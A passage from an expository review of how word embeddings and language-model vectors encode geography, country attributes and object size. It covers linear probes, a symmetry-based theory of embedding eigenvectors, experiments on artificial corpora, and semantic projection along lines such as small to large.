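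where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times each sense occurs. They checked this by merging random pairs of words in Wikipedia into artificial ambiguous words. With up to 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors of the merged words had an average cosine of .91 with the predicted ones.

A linear probe maps an average of vectors to the same average of positions. Suppose the vector for "Bismarck" is a weighted average of two senses, with three-quarters of the weight on the chancellor, whose contexts are associated with Berlin at 13°E, and one-quarter on the city at 101°W. The predicted longitude is then 0.75 × 13 − 0.25 × 101 = −15.5, or 15.5°W, which is in the Atlantic, far from both places.

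Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much accuracy improves when each place has its own vector. The study fitted ridge probes to a worldwide set of almost 40,000 places, using two kinds of vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text. One kind averaged the vectors of the words in a place's name. The other gave each Wikipedia article its own vector, learned partly from the words around links to that article, so the city of Bismarck and the chancellor had separate vectors. On 5,984 held-out places, R² was higher with article vectors than with averaged name vectors, rising from .61 to .79 for latitude and from .66 to .79 for longitude.

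The median error fell much less, from 2,879 to 2,448 km. That would happen if ambiguity ruined a minority of predictions, because very large errors strongly affect squared error but barely change the median. Some of the gain must have other causes, however. The article vectors were also trained on links between articles, and averaging the vectors of separate words represents a name like "New York" poorly.

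The same study shows how much depends on the choice of places. With GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words, its median error was 3,480 km, against 2,116 km in the test by Konkol and colleagues, who used only fairly well-known cities with one-word names. (Language models were more accurate than either kind of static vector; what that shows, and whether any of these probes find much more than the right country, is a separate question.)

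Adding context does not remove the problem completely. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) tested five text encoders, which turn a place name and the words around it into vectors. The encoders had to match each name to an entry in a gazetteer, a directory of places. They often chose a place extremely far from the correct one. For a query about places in Australia, one encoder listed Austria among its top ten results.

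### Reading a database out of the vectors

A probe can also be trained to predict attributes other than coordinates. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tried to predict everything that Freebase, a large public database, recorded about countries and cities. They used 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on 100 billion words of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The countries had 707 numeric attributes, many of them the same statistic in different years, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank.

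They rescaled each numeric attribute to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate logistic regression for each. Logistic regression is a linear probe whose output passes through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. They used 60% of the countries for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. This left only 156 countries to fit 1,000 weights, but adding a penalty on large weights did not improve the results, possibly because they fitted the weights in small steps, which can itself keep them small.

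To score the numeric predictions, Gupta and colleagues used ranks. Suppose Germany has 80 million people, Spain 36 million and the Netherlands 17 million. A prediction of 56 million for Spain still puts it second, so it counts as correct. A prediction of 16 million puts Spain below the Netherlands, which is an error of one place. The normalised rank score is calculated in three steps:

1. For each test country, count the countries whose true values lie between its predicted and its true value.
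2. Take the median of these counts over the test countries and divide it by the length of the whole list, which includes the countries used for fitting.
3. Average the results over all attributes.

A score of 0 is perfect, and .10 means predictions are typically off by a tenth of the list. The vectors scored .22 for countries, compared with .35 for a baseline that always guesses the mean. For cities, the scores were .25 and .35. As an upper limit on performance, a model given the database's own values as input scored .14 for countries and .21 for cities.

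The mean is a poor guess for many of these attributes. A few huge countries pull the average population far above that of a typical country, so guessing the mean scores .42 for population. Always guessing the middle value would score about .25 on any attribute, since half of all countries lie within a quarter of the list from the middle. A score of .22 is only slightly better than that, and the cities' .25 is no better. These averages combine attributes with very different scores, which the table shows for the main groups with data on roughly 100 countries or more.

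| Attribute group | Vectors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | .07 | .30 |
| GDP per person | .11 | .27 |
| National income per person | .12 | .28 |
| CO₂ emissions per person | .12 | .25 |
| Fertility rate | .12 | .24 |
| Telephone calling code | .12 | .27 |
| Internet users, % of population | .13 | .32 |
| National income | .16 | .31 |
| Population growth | .19 | .31 |
| Military spending, % of GDP | .20 | .27 |
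| Real GDP | .20 | .34 |
| Life expectancy | .20 | .24 |
| Electricity use per person | .22 | .36 |
| Nominal GDP | .22 | .34 |
| Energy use per person | .23 | .39 |
| Population | .25 | .42 |
| Numeric ISO code | .26 | .23 |
| Year of national anthem | .27 | .43 |
| GDP growth | .28 | .41 |

Location had the best score of any group, .07, which corresponds to an error of about 18 places in a list of 260 if every country has a value. Most of the groups with the worst scores had little data. Freebase had the minimum wage for only 17 countries (a score of .63) and average rainfall for only four (.50). The vectors also did worse than the baseline on government debt, military casualties and the date a country was founded.

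Among the yes-or-no attributes, the probes again did best on geography. They were right about a country's continent 98% of the time, compared with 84% for always giving the more common answer. They did only slightly better than that baseline on form of government (84% against 81%) and no better on currency (89% for both).

### Contextual support

Gupta and colleagues attribute these differences partly to the amount of data and partly to what they call contextual support, the degree to which an attribute affects the words people use around a name. For example, telephone calling codes follow region. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, those beginning with 3 belong to southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. A vector that contains information about a country's region therefore also contains information about its calling code. The numeric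 country codes assigned by the standards body ISO run in roughly alphabetical order. A country's place in the alphabet doesn't affect how people write about it, and the probe did worse than the baseline on these codes.

A word's vector summarizes all the contexts in which the word occurs, and a probe can only use features that many countries share to different degrees. For example, "broadband" occurs near the names of many rich countries, so it can help a probe predict the income of a country it was not fitted on. A large corpus may well state that Spain's ISO code is 724, but this hardly helps a probe predict ISO codes, because the occurrence of "724" near "Spain" gives no information about Portugal.

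The same reasoning explains why GDP per person (.11) was easier to predict than total GDP (.22). Wealth shows in how people write about daily life in a country. India's total GDP is far larger than Luxembourg's mainly because India has many more people, and population has less effect on the words around a country's name.

*Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities* (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2017), a follow-up, found the same limit for facts that link two names. The model took a country's vector and had to produce the vector of a related name, such as the country's continent or capital. It did well on continents and badly on the currency a country formerly used, even though texts often mention such currencies. People express that fact with a specific sentence pattern ("X used to pay with Y"), and an embedding that ignores word order loses the pattern. Facts with many correct answers,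 such as a country's provinces, were also hard, probably because the model learned to predict an average of the answers that resembled none of them.

### Where the predicted locations go wrong

Gupta and colleagues also compared the distances between predicted locations with the real distances. For cities the correlation was .88, while the cosines between the same cities' vectors correlated with real distance at only −.45 (negative because cities with similar vectors tend to be close together). The predicted distances therefore account for 77% of the variance in real distances and the cosines for 20%, so cosine similarity alone misses much of the geographic information in the vectors. For countries the correlations were .49 and −.36. The weaker result may be partly due to the smaller number of countries available for fitting, 156 compared with nearly 1,000 cities.

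The fitted map also removed some cultural distortions. The cosines place German cities much further from Spanish cities than they really are, and cities within each country slightly too close together. Both distortions disappeared in the predicted coordinates. Mexican and Spanish cities were still too close, but much less so than in the cosines. A fitted map can learn to ignore a shared language when the cities used to fit it include some that share a language but are on different continents.

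The probe also moved Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America, and put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean. Gupta and colleagues attribute the first error to the pull of a cultural centre. For the second, they suggest that the probe places little-known islands closer to the Seychelles and Mauritius, the typical beautiful islands. They did not test these explanations, and the Pacific error may have a simpler cause. Their model predicts longitude as a single number, but Pacific states lie on both sides of the date line, with Nauru at about 167° and French Polynesia at about −150°. If a country's embedding indicates that it is a Pacific island but not which side of the line it is on, the probe will predict a longitude between these values, a range that includes the Indian Ocean. The three coordinates that Konkol and colleagues used would prevent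 this kind of error.

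## Why word statistics contain a map

Embedding programs receive no coordinates, so if a linear probe finds a direction in the vectors along which location varies, that direction must come from the co-occurrence counts. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues derive these directions from one main assumption, that the association between two place names in text depends only on the distance between the places. They show which patterns in the counts an embedding keeps, then work out what those patterns look like when association depends on distance.

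### Which patterns an embedding keeps

Skip-gram vectors are too short to reproduce the whole PMI table, and Levy and Goldberg's proof does not settle which parts of it survive. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version of word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the training objective with an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small, and weighted the word pairs so that frequent ones would not dominate. The dot product of two words' vectors then approximates

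M(x, y) = [P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)] / ½[P(x, y) + P(x)P(y)]

where the probabilities are the same as in the formula for PMI. M is the excess of real co-occurrences over chance, divided by the average of the two. It is 0 when two words meet as often as chance predicts, and it is close to PMI (in natural logarithms) for pairs that are not far from chance. Unlike PMI, it always stays between −2 and 2. In the invented counts for Memphis, Chicago occurred with it 4 times as often as chance, which gives an M of 1.20 and a PMI of 1.39. Nashville, at 20 times chance, has an M of 1.81 and a PMI of 3.00. A pair that never co-occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity, so it cannot overwhelm the rest of the table.

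This table is symmetric, so it can be split into patterns called eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one for each word. Multiplying the table by this list gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue, which measures how much the pattern contributes to the table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues proved that the simplified model with d dimensions learns the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each component of a word's vector is the word's score in one of these eigenvectors times the square root of its eigenvalue. When training starts from small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors one after another, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue.

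The simplified model behaves much like word2vec. After training on 2 billion words of Wikipedia with 200 dimensions, word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, the simplified model 65.1%, and vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M 66.3%. Vectors from a compressed table of positive PMI scored only 50.6%. The three largest components of both word2vec and the simplified model corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the geography component in the simplified model included "bay", "adjacent", "north" and "junction", so it probably separates text about places from other text and contains little information about where any particular place is. The tests did not include GloVe.

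### Three towns on a line

A small example shows how a table of associations can contain positions. Towns A, B and C lie one unit apart along a road. The association between two towns is 1 at distance 0 (a town with itself), 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the differences between the towns matter for a map, so the next step is to subtract the average of the three vectors from each one. In the table, this means subtracting the row mean and column mean from each cell and adding back the overall mean.

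| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.444 | −0.139 | −0.306 |
| B | −0.139 | 0.278 | −0.139 |
| C | −0.306 | −0.139 | 0.444 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1) gives 0.444 + 0.306 = 0.75 for A, −0.139 + 0.139 = 0 for B, and −0.75 for C. The result is the original list times 0.75, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75. This is the largest eigenvalue, and the scores in its eigenvector give the order of the towns along the road. The next eigenvector, (1, −2, 1), has eigenvalue 0.417 and separates the middle town from the two ends. The list (−1, 0, 1) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75, so the associations do not determine which end of the road is which. MDS has the same ambiguity between north and south.

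Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the towns' vectors: (0.61, 0.26) for A, (0, −0.53) for B and (−0.61, 0.26) for C. These points form a bend, although the road is straight. A and B are 1 unit apart, but A and C are only 1.22 units apart, when C should be twice as far from A as B is. The bend appears because association falls by 0.5 over the first step and by only 0.25 over the second. An MDS map that reproduced these distances would show the bend. A linear probe can multiply the first number by 1.63 and ignore the second, which puts the towns at their correct positions of 1, 0 and −1.

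### Grids, waves and globes

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that moving two places by the same amount in the same direction leaves their association unchanged:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) × C(distance between x and y)

C can be almost any function of distance, but the basic theorem requires the places to lie on an evenly spaced grid that wraps around, so that the last place in a row is next to the first, as December is next to January. The vectors must have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. For simplicity, the main text also assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues. The table for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive, so an appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker condition.

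Under these assumptions, every component is a wave over the map, and a place's score is the sine or cosine of its position. This is because every place on the grid has the same arrangement of neighbours. Multiplying the table by a wave takes a weighted sum of the wave's values around each place, with the same weights everywhere. This can change the wave's size but not its shape, so the wave is an eigenvector.

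The function C determines how large each wave is. In text, association falls roughly exponentially with the interval between two months or two historical years. With an exponential C, the eigenvalue of a wave is proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

where σ is the distance over which association falls to about 37% of its value, and k is higher for waves that rise and fall more often. If positions run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1, the second-slowest wave has 27% of the slowest wave's eigenvalue and the third-slowest 12%. An embedding that keeps only the largest eigenvectors therefore keeps the slow waves, which show roughly where a place is, and loses the fine detail.

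A probe can rebuild a coordinate from these waves because any position x between −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of sines:

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

Each extra wave makes the sum more accurate. If the probe uses the r largest components and the map has D dimensions, the squared error of the best probe, as a share of the variance in position, is at most

(6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

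for a large grid, where V is 2 for a line and π for a plane. The error limit therefore falls as r^(−1/D). Bringing it down to 10% takes 14 components on a line but 145 on a plane. A plane needs more because waves run across it in every direction, and only those that run exactly north–south help to predict latitude.

The wrap-around makes the task harder than on most real maps. Where the two ends of the grid meet, the coordinate jumps from 1 to −1, much as longitude jumps at the date line, and smooth waves reproduce jumps poorly. On a line that wraps around, the slowest wave accounts for only 61% of the variance in position. Karkada and colleagues also solved the case of a line with two open ends and an exponential C. The slowest wave in their solution accounts for about 95% of the variance when σ = 1.

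They proved the error limit only for grids that wrap around, and it applies to places whose coordinates the probe already has, not to held-out ones. They tested how fast the error falls using the years 1900 to 2020, not places. The world map that Konkol and colleagues made with GloVe vectors provides some indirect evidence for places. Going from 50 to 300 dimensions cut the square of the mean error by a factor of 2.1, and the formula r^(−1/2) gives a factor of 2.4. The agreement may be luck, since the proof doesn't cover those cities, which were held out and lie on a globe.

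Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including that of a sphere, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. If association depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves. The three that vary most slowly are the three coordinates that Konkol and colleagues used to place cities on the globe. With perfect symmetry, and association that falls smoothly with distance, three components would therefore be enough to locate every city. Real probes keep improving up to hundreds of dimensions, which suggests that much of what the largest components contain is unrelated to location.

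Storan and colleagues applied this to the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had found that probes could decode the positions of stars and constellations from the internal vectors of most of the language models they tested. In five of the seven models Storan and colleagues examined, the components appeared in the predicted order, from slow waves to faster ones. They also made vectors from four star-observing guides totaling only 131,000 words. The three largest components matched the real positions with an average cosine of .55, versus .22 when they shuffled the positions among the objects.

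They had picked these guides from 24 astronomy books because association in them correlated with closeness in the sky. The result therefore shows what happens when text has the symmetry, not that astronomy books usually have it. More text doesn't help if writers seldom use the names in a way that depends on position. In a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, the correlation was .01 because most uses of the names had nothing to do with the sky.

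### How well real places fit

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory for places on the 48 contiguous US states. The states vary in size and do not form a grid, so no formula gives the eigenvectors. The researchers built an artificial table in which the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. They compared these with the largest components of three sets of real vectors: word vectors trained on Wikipedia, vectors from the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and internal vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B.

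In all three, the largest components changed slowly across the country, much as in the artificial table. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Karkada and colleagues judged the match by looking at maps, without reporting a score. They also chose the strength and range of the artificial association by eye, though they say the patterns depend little on this choice. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the largest component because it reflected whether the model splits a state's name into two pieces, as with "West Virginia".

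More importantly, Storan and colleagues checked the symmetry itself only for months and years. For months it holds well. When they replaced the association of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, these averages accounted for 87% of the variation. There is no such figure for the states. For cities, Gupta and colleagues provide a rough indication. They found that the cosines between city vectors accounted for 20% of the variance in real distances. That figure understates the relation if it is curved, as the theory predicts, but other influences could still account for much of the variance.

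Real places differ from the ideal grid in several ways:

- **Edges.** A country has borders and coasts, so places there have neighbours on only some sides. When Karkada and colleagues calculated vectors for square grids with open edges, the centre of the grid kept its shape and the edges came out distorted.
- **Prominence.** Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve formed by the vectors for historical years has kinks at those dates. Places known for one major event may have a similar effect on a map.
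- **Borders and languages.** Two cities in the same country usually have more in common in text than two equally distant cities on either side of a border. The text-based map of the Middle East, which mostly sorted cities by country, is an example.

A linear probe can still work if these other influences are largely separate from location. Suppose two cities co-occur twice as often if they are near each other, and 1.5 times as often if both are ports. If the two effects are independent, nearby ports co-occur three times as often as chance. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns this product into a sum of a location term and a port term. Karkada and colleagues analyzed a model of this kind that combines season with yes-or-no attributes, and proved that each of its eigenvectors reflects either season or attributes, not both. The same algebra works for location. Only the location term then has to depend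 on distance, and the probe can leave out the rest.

This would explain why the fitted map of Gupta and colleagues reproduced the distances between cities much better than cosines did. But language, religion and wealth all vary with location, so the map does not fully separate location from them. That may be why Mexican and Spanish cities stayed too close on it.

### Ordinary words that carry location

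So far, translation symmetry is only an assumption. Karkada and colleagues explain how it could arise from a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words people use. Their main example is the time of year. The words "December" and "ski" appear more often than usual in text about winter, as do "August" and "beach" in text about summer.

Text can associate the names of nearby towns even if no one writes about how far apart the towns are. Suppose half of a country's news is about the coast and half about the mountains. The ports A and B each appear at 1.5 times their average rate in coastal stories and 0.5 times in mountain stories, and the reverse is true of the mountain town C. Even if writers choose the names independently within each kind of story, A and B co-occur (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as expected by chance, while A and C co-occur only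 (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 times as often.

In the full model, the latent variable t is continuous, and each word x has a centre t(x) around which it is most common:

P(x | t) = P(x) × [1 + g(t − t(x))]

where g is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. Averaging over all values of t gives an association that depends only on the difference between the two words' centres. Translation symmetry therefore follows from the model, provided that g has the same shape for every word and that the centres are evenly spread.

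The model also predicts that a map can survive without any direct co-occurrences between place names. If "ferry" follows the same pattern as the two ports, it co-occurs with each of them 1.25 times as often as expected by chance. Deleting every passage that mentions both A and B would still leave their shared associations with "ferry", "harbour" and many other words, so compressing the table would give the two names similar vectors. The latent variable's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words whose use depends on it, whereas deleting the associations among a few names changes only a fixed number of cells. With enough other words, the deletion has almost no effect on the leading eigenvectors.

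Karkada and colleagues tested this on the names of the months. They took a table of co-occurrence counts for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set the association between every two months to exactly what chance would give. Then they made 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the researchers left "May" out of the drawing because it is also a common verb. The dot products between the months' vectors were also close to the associations that had been erased. This works only if the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the table has columns, because vectors long enough to reproduce every cell would also reproduce the chance values.

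They then repeated the test with only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words. The months came out in order again, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had selected seasonal words whose association with the months followed the calendar, so the choice was not neutral. The test with the full vocabulary avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

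The paper's abstract describes the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the actual procedure was milder. It kept some co-occurrences between months and seasonal words that deleting those sentences would have removed. Results for analogies suggest that the difference may not matter much. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) erased the associations between pairs such as "king" and "queen" and found that accuracy on analogies hardly fell. They also cite an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues, which removed the sentences containing such pairs and found that the analogies persisted.

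Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, but they did not erase the associations between place names to test it.

### A corpus with only city names

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this account. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, concluded that standard embedding methods need direct co-occurrence between city names to reproduce a map. They invented maps of 20 cities placed at random, in clusters or in a circle. They wrote a short statement about every ordered pair of cities, giving 380 statements per map. One version of the statements used "near to" and "far from" ("A is near to B"), and the other used the four compass directions ("A is north of B").

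From these statements they generated artificial corpora of 10,000 statements each. Every statement occurred equally often in some corpora, while statements about nearby cities occurred more often in others. (The paper's formula gives distant cities the higher probability, but this is probably a misprint, because such a corpus should not produce accurate maps.) They turned each model's similarities into a map with MDS and scored the map with affine bidimensional regression. The table shows the lowest and highest r for each model across the three layouts and two kinds of statement.

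| Model | All statements equally often | Nearby cities more often |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | .20 to .41 | .09 to .87 |
| Word2vec (CBOW version) | .11 to .77 | .67 to .99 |
| GloVe | .06 to .77 | .88 to 1.00 |
| Positive PMI | .11 to .47 | .96 to 1.00 |
| Instance-based model | .83 to 1.00 | .84 to 1.00 |

When all statements were equally common, only two of the 24 maps from the standard models were significantly better than chance. Both were of the clustered layout, and even there GloVe did not separate the two clusters well. Most of the other scores were no better than the r of about .3 that an affine regression gives on 20 random points. When nearby cities co-occurred more often, 23 of the 24 maps were significant.

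The standard models failed because the pairwise counts in the equal-frequency corpora contain almost no geographic information. Every pair of cities occurs together equally often. For every "A is north of B" there is a "B is south of A", so A occurs with "north of" as often as with "south of", wherever it lies. The counts for "near to" show how many cities are close to A, but not which ones. In the theory, every pair of cities has the same association, so all the eigenvalues among the cities are equal and no pattern stands out as a map.

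The two results are therefore compatible. Both experiments make the direct associations between names uninformative, but Karkada and colleagues left about 25,000 other words in the table, many of which vary with the seasons. The corpora that Avery and colleagues made contain only city names and relation terms, so they have no words like "ferry" or "harbour" to connect two ports. Their result closely resembles the test with number words, in which the months lost their order because the other words carried no information about the season. Direct co-occurrence is necessary if no other words in the text vary with location, but newspapers and encyclopedias contain many that do.

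Evidence from real text suggests that both routes contribute. Recchia and Louwerse placed US cities using only direct associations with known towns, whereas the first newspaper maps came from samples so small that many pairs of cities probably never shared a paragraph. To measure how much each route contributes, someone would have to take a real corpus, delete every passage that names two places, and fit the map again.

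The instance-based model succeeded on all the corpora because it stores each statement separately instead of reducing the text to pairwise counts. To compare cities A and B, it goes through the other words in the corpus, including every other city C. It retrieves the statements that contain A and C and those that contain B and C, removes the names, and compares what is left. The similarity of A and B goes up if both are "far from" C, and down if A is "near to" C and B is "far from" it. Avery and colleagues modified an existing model to work this way. The procedure suits statements that consist of two names and a relation, and it might do worse on ordinary prose. Still, its success shows that a text can specify a map completely while its pairwise counts contain almost none of it. The theory of Karkada and colleagues explains the maps in word embeddings, which learn only from such counts, and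 does not limit what a model that uses whole sentences could learn.

### Scales with two ends, such as size

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on time and place, so applying it to object sizes is an inference. Sizes, like historical years, fall along a line with two open ends. If the association between two objects depended only on their difference in size, the largest component would rank the objects from small to large, as it ranked the three towns.

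That condition is unlikely to hold. People mention needles with thread but also with haystacks, and whales with krill. Storan and colleagues warn that many families of words will not have the symmetry the theory requires. Associations between object names seem to follow categories more closely than sizes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that the average association between words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in categories and subcategories. The largest components for a list of objects would then probably separate animals from tools before separating large things from small ones.

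Size could still have a smaller component of its own. Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as masculine or feminine, each of which independently affects which words appear nearby. The components of the resulting PMI table are these attributes, plus one component that is the same for all words. If large objects occur more often near words like "towering" and small ones near words like "tiny", the vectors could contain a direction for size, even though size has little effect on which objects occur together. A probe could find that direction, and a line drawn from "small" to "large" might also point along it.

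The model's attributes have only two values, so it predicts a division into large and small. For the embedding to rank objects in between, the effect on the surrounding words would have to increase gradually with size. The eigenvalue for size would also have to be among the few hundred largest, or the embedding would drop it.

Language models provide some indirect evidence. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for digits, months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", and found the clearest order among the adjectives. But the adjectives are an easy case because their whole meaning is size, while "needle" and "whale" have many other associations. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read the magnitude of numbers from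 two language models even though the numbers did not form a neat line or curve. A successful size probe would therefore not prove that objects lie along the kind of tidy scale that the theory predicts for calendar years.

If text produces a size scale, it may be logarithmic. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that language models space days, weeks, months and years roughly evenly, although a week is six days longer than a day and a year is eleven months longer than a month. On a similar scale for weight, a cat would be about halfway between a mouse and a cow.

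## Ranking objects by size along a line between opposites

An obvious place to look for a size direction in word vectors is along the line from "small" to "large". Grand, Blank and colleagues built a general method on this idea in *Semantic Projection* (2018), and later published a revised version of the study as *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022). Their method requires only a few words with opposite meanings, rather than the objects of known size that a linear probe needs to set its weights.

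### Calculating a score

Subtracting one opposite from the other gives a direction:

direction = large − small

An object's score is the distance that its vector reaches along this direction:

score = (object · direction) / length of direction

For example, let small = (1, 3) and large = (3, 1), two invented vectors. The direction from small to large is (2, −2), and its length is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

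| Word | Vector | Dot product with (2, −2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | (1, 3) | 2 − 6 = −4 | −1.41 |
| mouse | (1, 2) | 2 − 4 = −2 | −0.71 |
| horse | (3, 2) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.71 |
| large | (3, 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1.41 |
| whale | (4, 1) | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2.12 |

The scores put the three animals in the right order. The whale scores higher than "large" because the line continues past the words that define it. The horse scores 1.41 above the mouse and the whale scores 1.41 above the horse, but the scores have no units, so these gaps don't correspond to any number of metres or kilograms.

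An object's score depends only on its vector's position along the line, so two vectors can be far apart and still have similar scores. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are fairly similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Their scores can be similar on the line from "small" to "large", while a line from "safe" to "dangerous" separates them.

Grand and colleagues used three words at each end of the size scale: "large", "big" and "huge", and "small", "little" and "tiny". They subtracted the vector of each word in the second group from the vector of each word in the first, and averaged the nine differences. Each word occurs in three of the differences, so the result equals the average vector of the three words for large minus the average vector of the three words for small. The compass formulas that Gatti and colleagues applied to European capitals are closely related, with "North"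 and "South" as the opposites.

Averaging matters because the nine lines for a feature do not agree closely. The mean cosine between one line and the average of the other eight was .533, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. This overstates the agreement because the lines share words. For example, large − small has a word in common with four of the other eight. If the six word vectors were unrelated, with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the cosine would still be about .43.

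### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Grand and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. They chose nine categories (animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names), most with 50 words each, and 17 features, from size and speed to religiosity. Many of the 153 possible pairings of a category with a feature make little sense, such as first names by temperature, so the researchers selected 56, partly by their own judgement and partly by asking 50 people how likely they would be to describe each category by that feature.

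For each pairing, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labeled with the same words that defined the direction, so for size one end read "small, little or tiny". The researchers dropped four pairings, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed with each other, leaving 52 pairings.

The target is therefore an average of people's size ratings, not measured sizes. Ratings of familiar animals no doubt largely follow real size, but a slider cannot show the true proportions, since a whale can weigh more than a million times as much as a mouse. Mythological creatures have no real size to compare with the ratings.

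The researchers scored each pairing by the ordinary correlation between projections and ratings. They also measured the share of all pairs of items that the projection put in the same order as the raters did, which would be 50% by chance. They counted a pairing as significant only if it passed on both measures.

| | Preprint (2018) | Published version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Median r | .47 | .47 |
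| Median share of pairs in the right order | 65% | 65% |
| Significant pairings, out of 52 | 31 | 32 |
| Median agreement among raters (r) | .76 | .94 |
| Median r, adjusted for agreement | .61 | .52 |

A correlation of .47 accounts for 22% of the variance in the ratings. No method could predict the part of the ratings that is noise, so the researchers also adjusted the figure for how well the raters agreed. The preprint compared each rater with the average of the others. The published version compared the average of half the raters with the average of the other half, which gives higher agreement because individual differences cancel out. This is the better standard because the projections are also compared with an average. By this standard, the median projection accounts for 27% of the variance that any method could predict.

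Results varied widely between pairings. Gender worked best, with an r of .94 for first names and .92 for professions, and both gender and danger gave significant results in every category tested. At the other extreme, the correlation was −.16 for cities by cost, −.13 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors, and −.09 for clothing by cost. Disagreement among raters explains only a little of this variation. Across the 52 pairings, the correlation between rater agreement and the projection's success was .39, and only .17 when success meant putting pairs in the right order. Grand and colleagues suggest that some properties leave weaker traces because people describe them inconsistently or seldom write about them.

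GloVe did better than the alternatives. The median r was .41 with fastText, .33 with word2vec, .42 with the language model BERT, and .26 with ELMo, an older language model.

### Animals, creatures, states and cities

Four of the 52 pairings concern size, and one more concerns weight.

| Pairing | r | Pairs in the right order | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythological creatures by size | .70 | 76% | Yes |
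| Animals by size | .67 | 74% | Yes |
| US states by size | .35 | 58% | No |
| World cities by size | .14 | 56% | No |
| Animals by weight | .07 | 51% | No |

The ranking of animals is good by the study's standards but still rough. The projection put roughly 146 of the 561 pairs of animals in the wrong order. With only 34 animals, the correlation is also uncertain (95% confidence interval .51 to .80).

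The correlation is highest for imaginary creatures, so the size direction seems to reflect how people describe things. For real animals, those descriptions agree fairly well with actual size.

The failure on weight supports the same conclusion. Larger animals are nearly always heavier, so a direction that followed physical bulk should rank animals about equally well by size and by weight. The vectors contain enough information to rank the animals by size, and therefore roughly by weight, but ranking them along the line between words for weight does not recover that order. This may be because such words have many other uses, as in "heavy rain" and "light blue".

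Counting mentions may rank cities by size better than projection does, since newspaper mentions matched population well in Louwerse and Zwaan's study. The comparison is loose, because they used census populations and only American cities. Grand and colleagues also chose the cities that English speakers mention most, which probably left out most small cities and made the rest harder to rank.

### Using only one end of the line

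Grand and colleagues found that subtracting one end of a scale from the other ranked objects better than using one end alone, such as by checking whether an elephant's vector is closer to "huge" than a mouse's is. When they projected the objects onto the average vector for just one end, the median r in the preprint fell from .47 to .18 for the end that means more of a feature ("large, big, huge") and to 0 for the end that means less. The published version gives a combined median of .06. Even when the researchers picked whichever end worked better for each pairing, the results were worse than with both. Measuring the distance from each object to one end did worse still.

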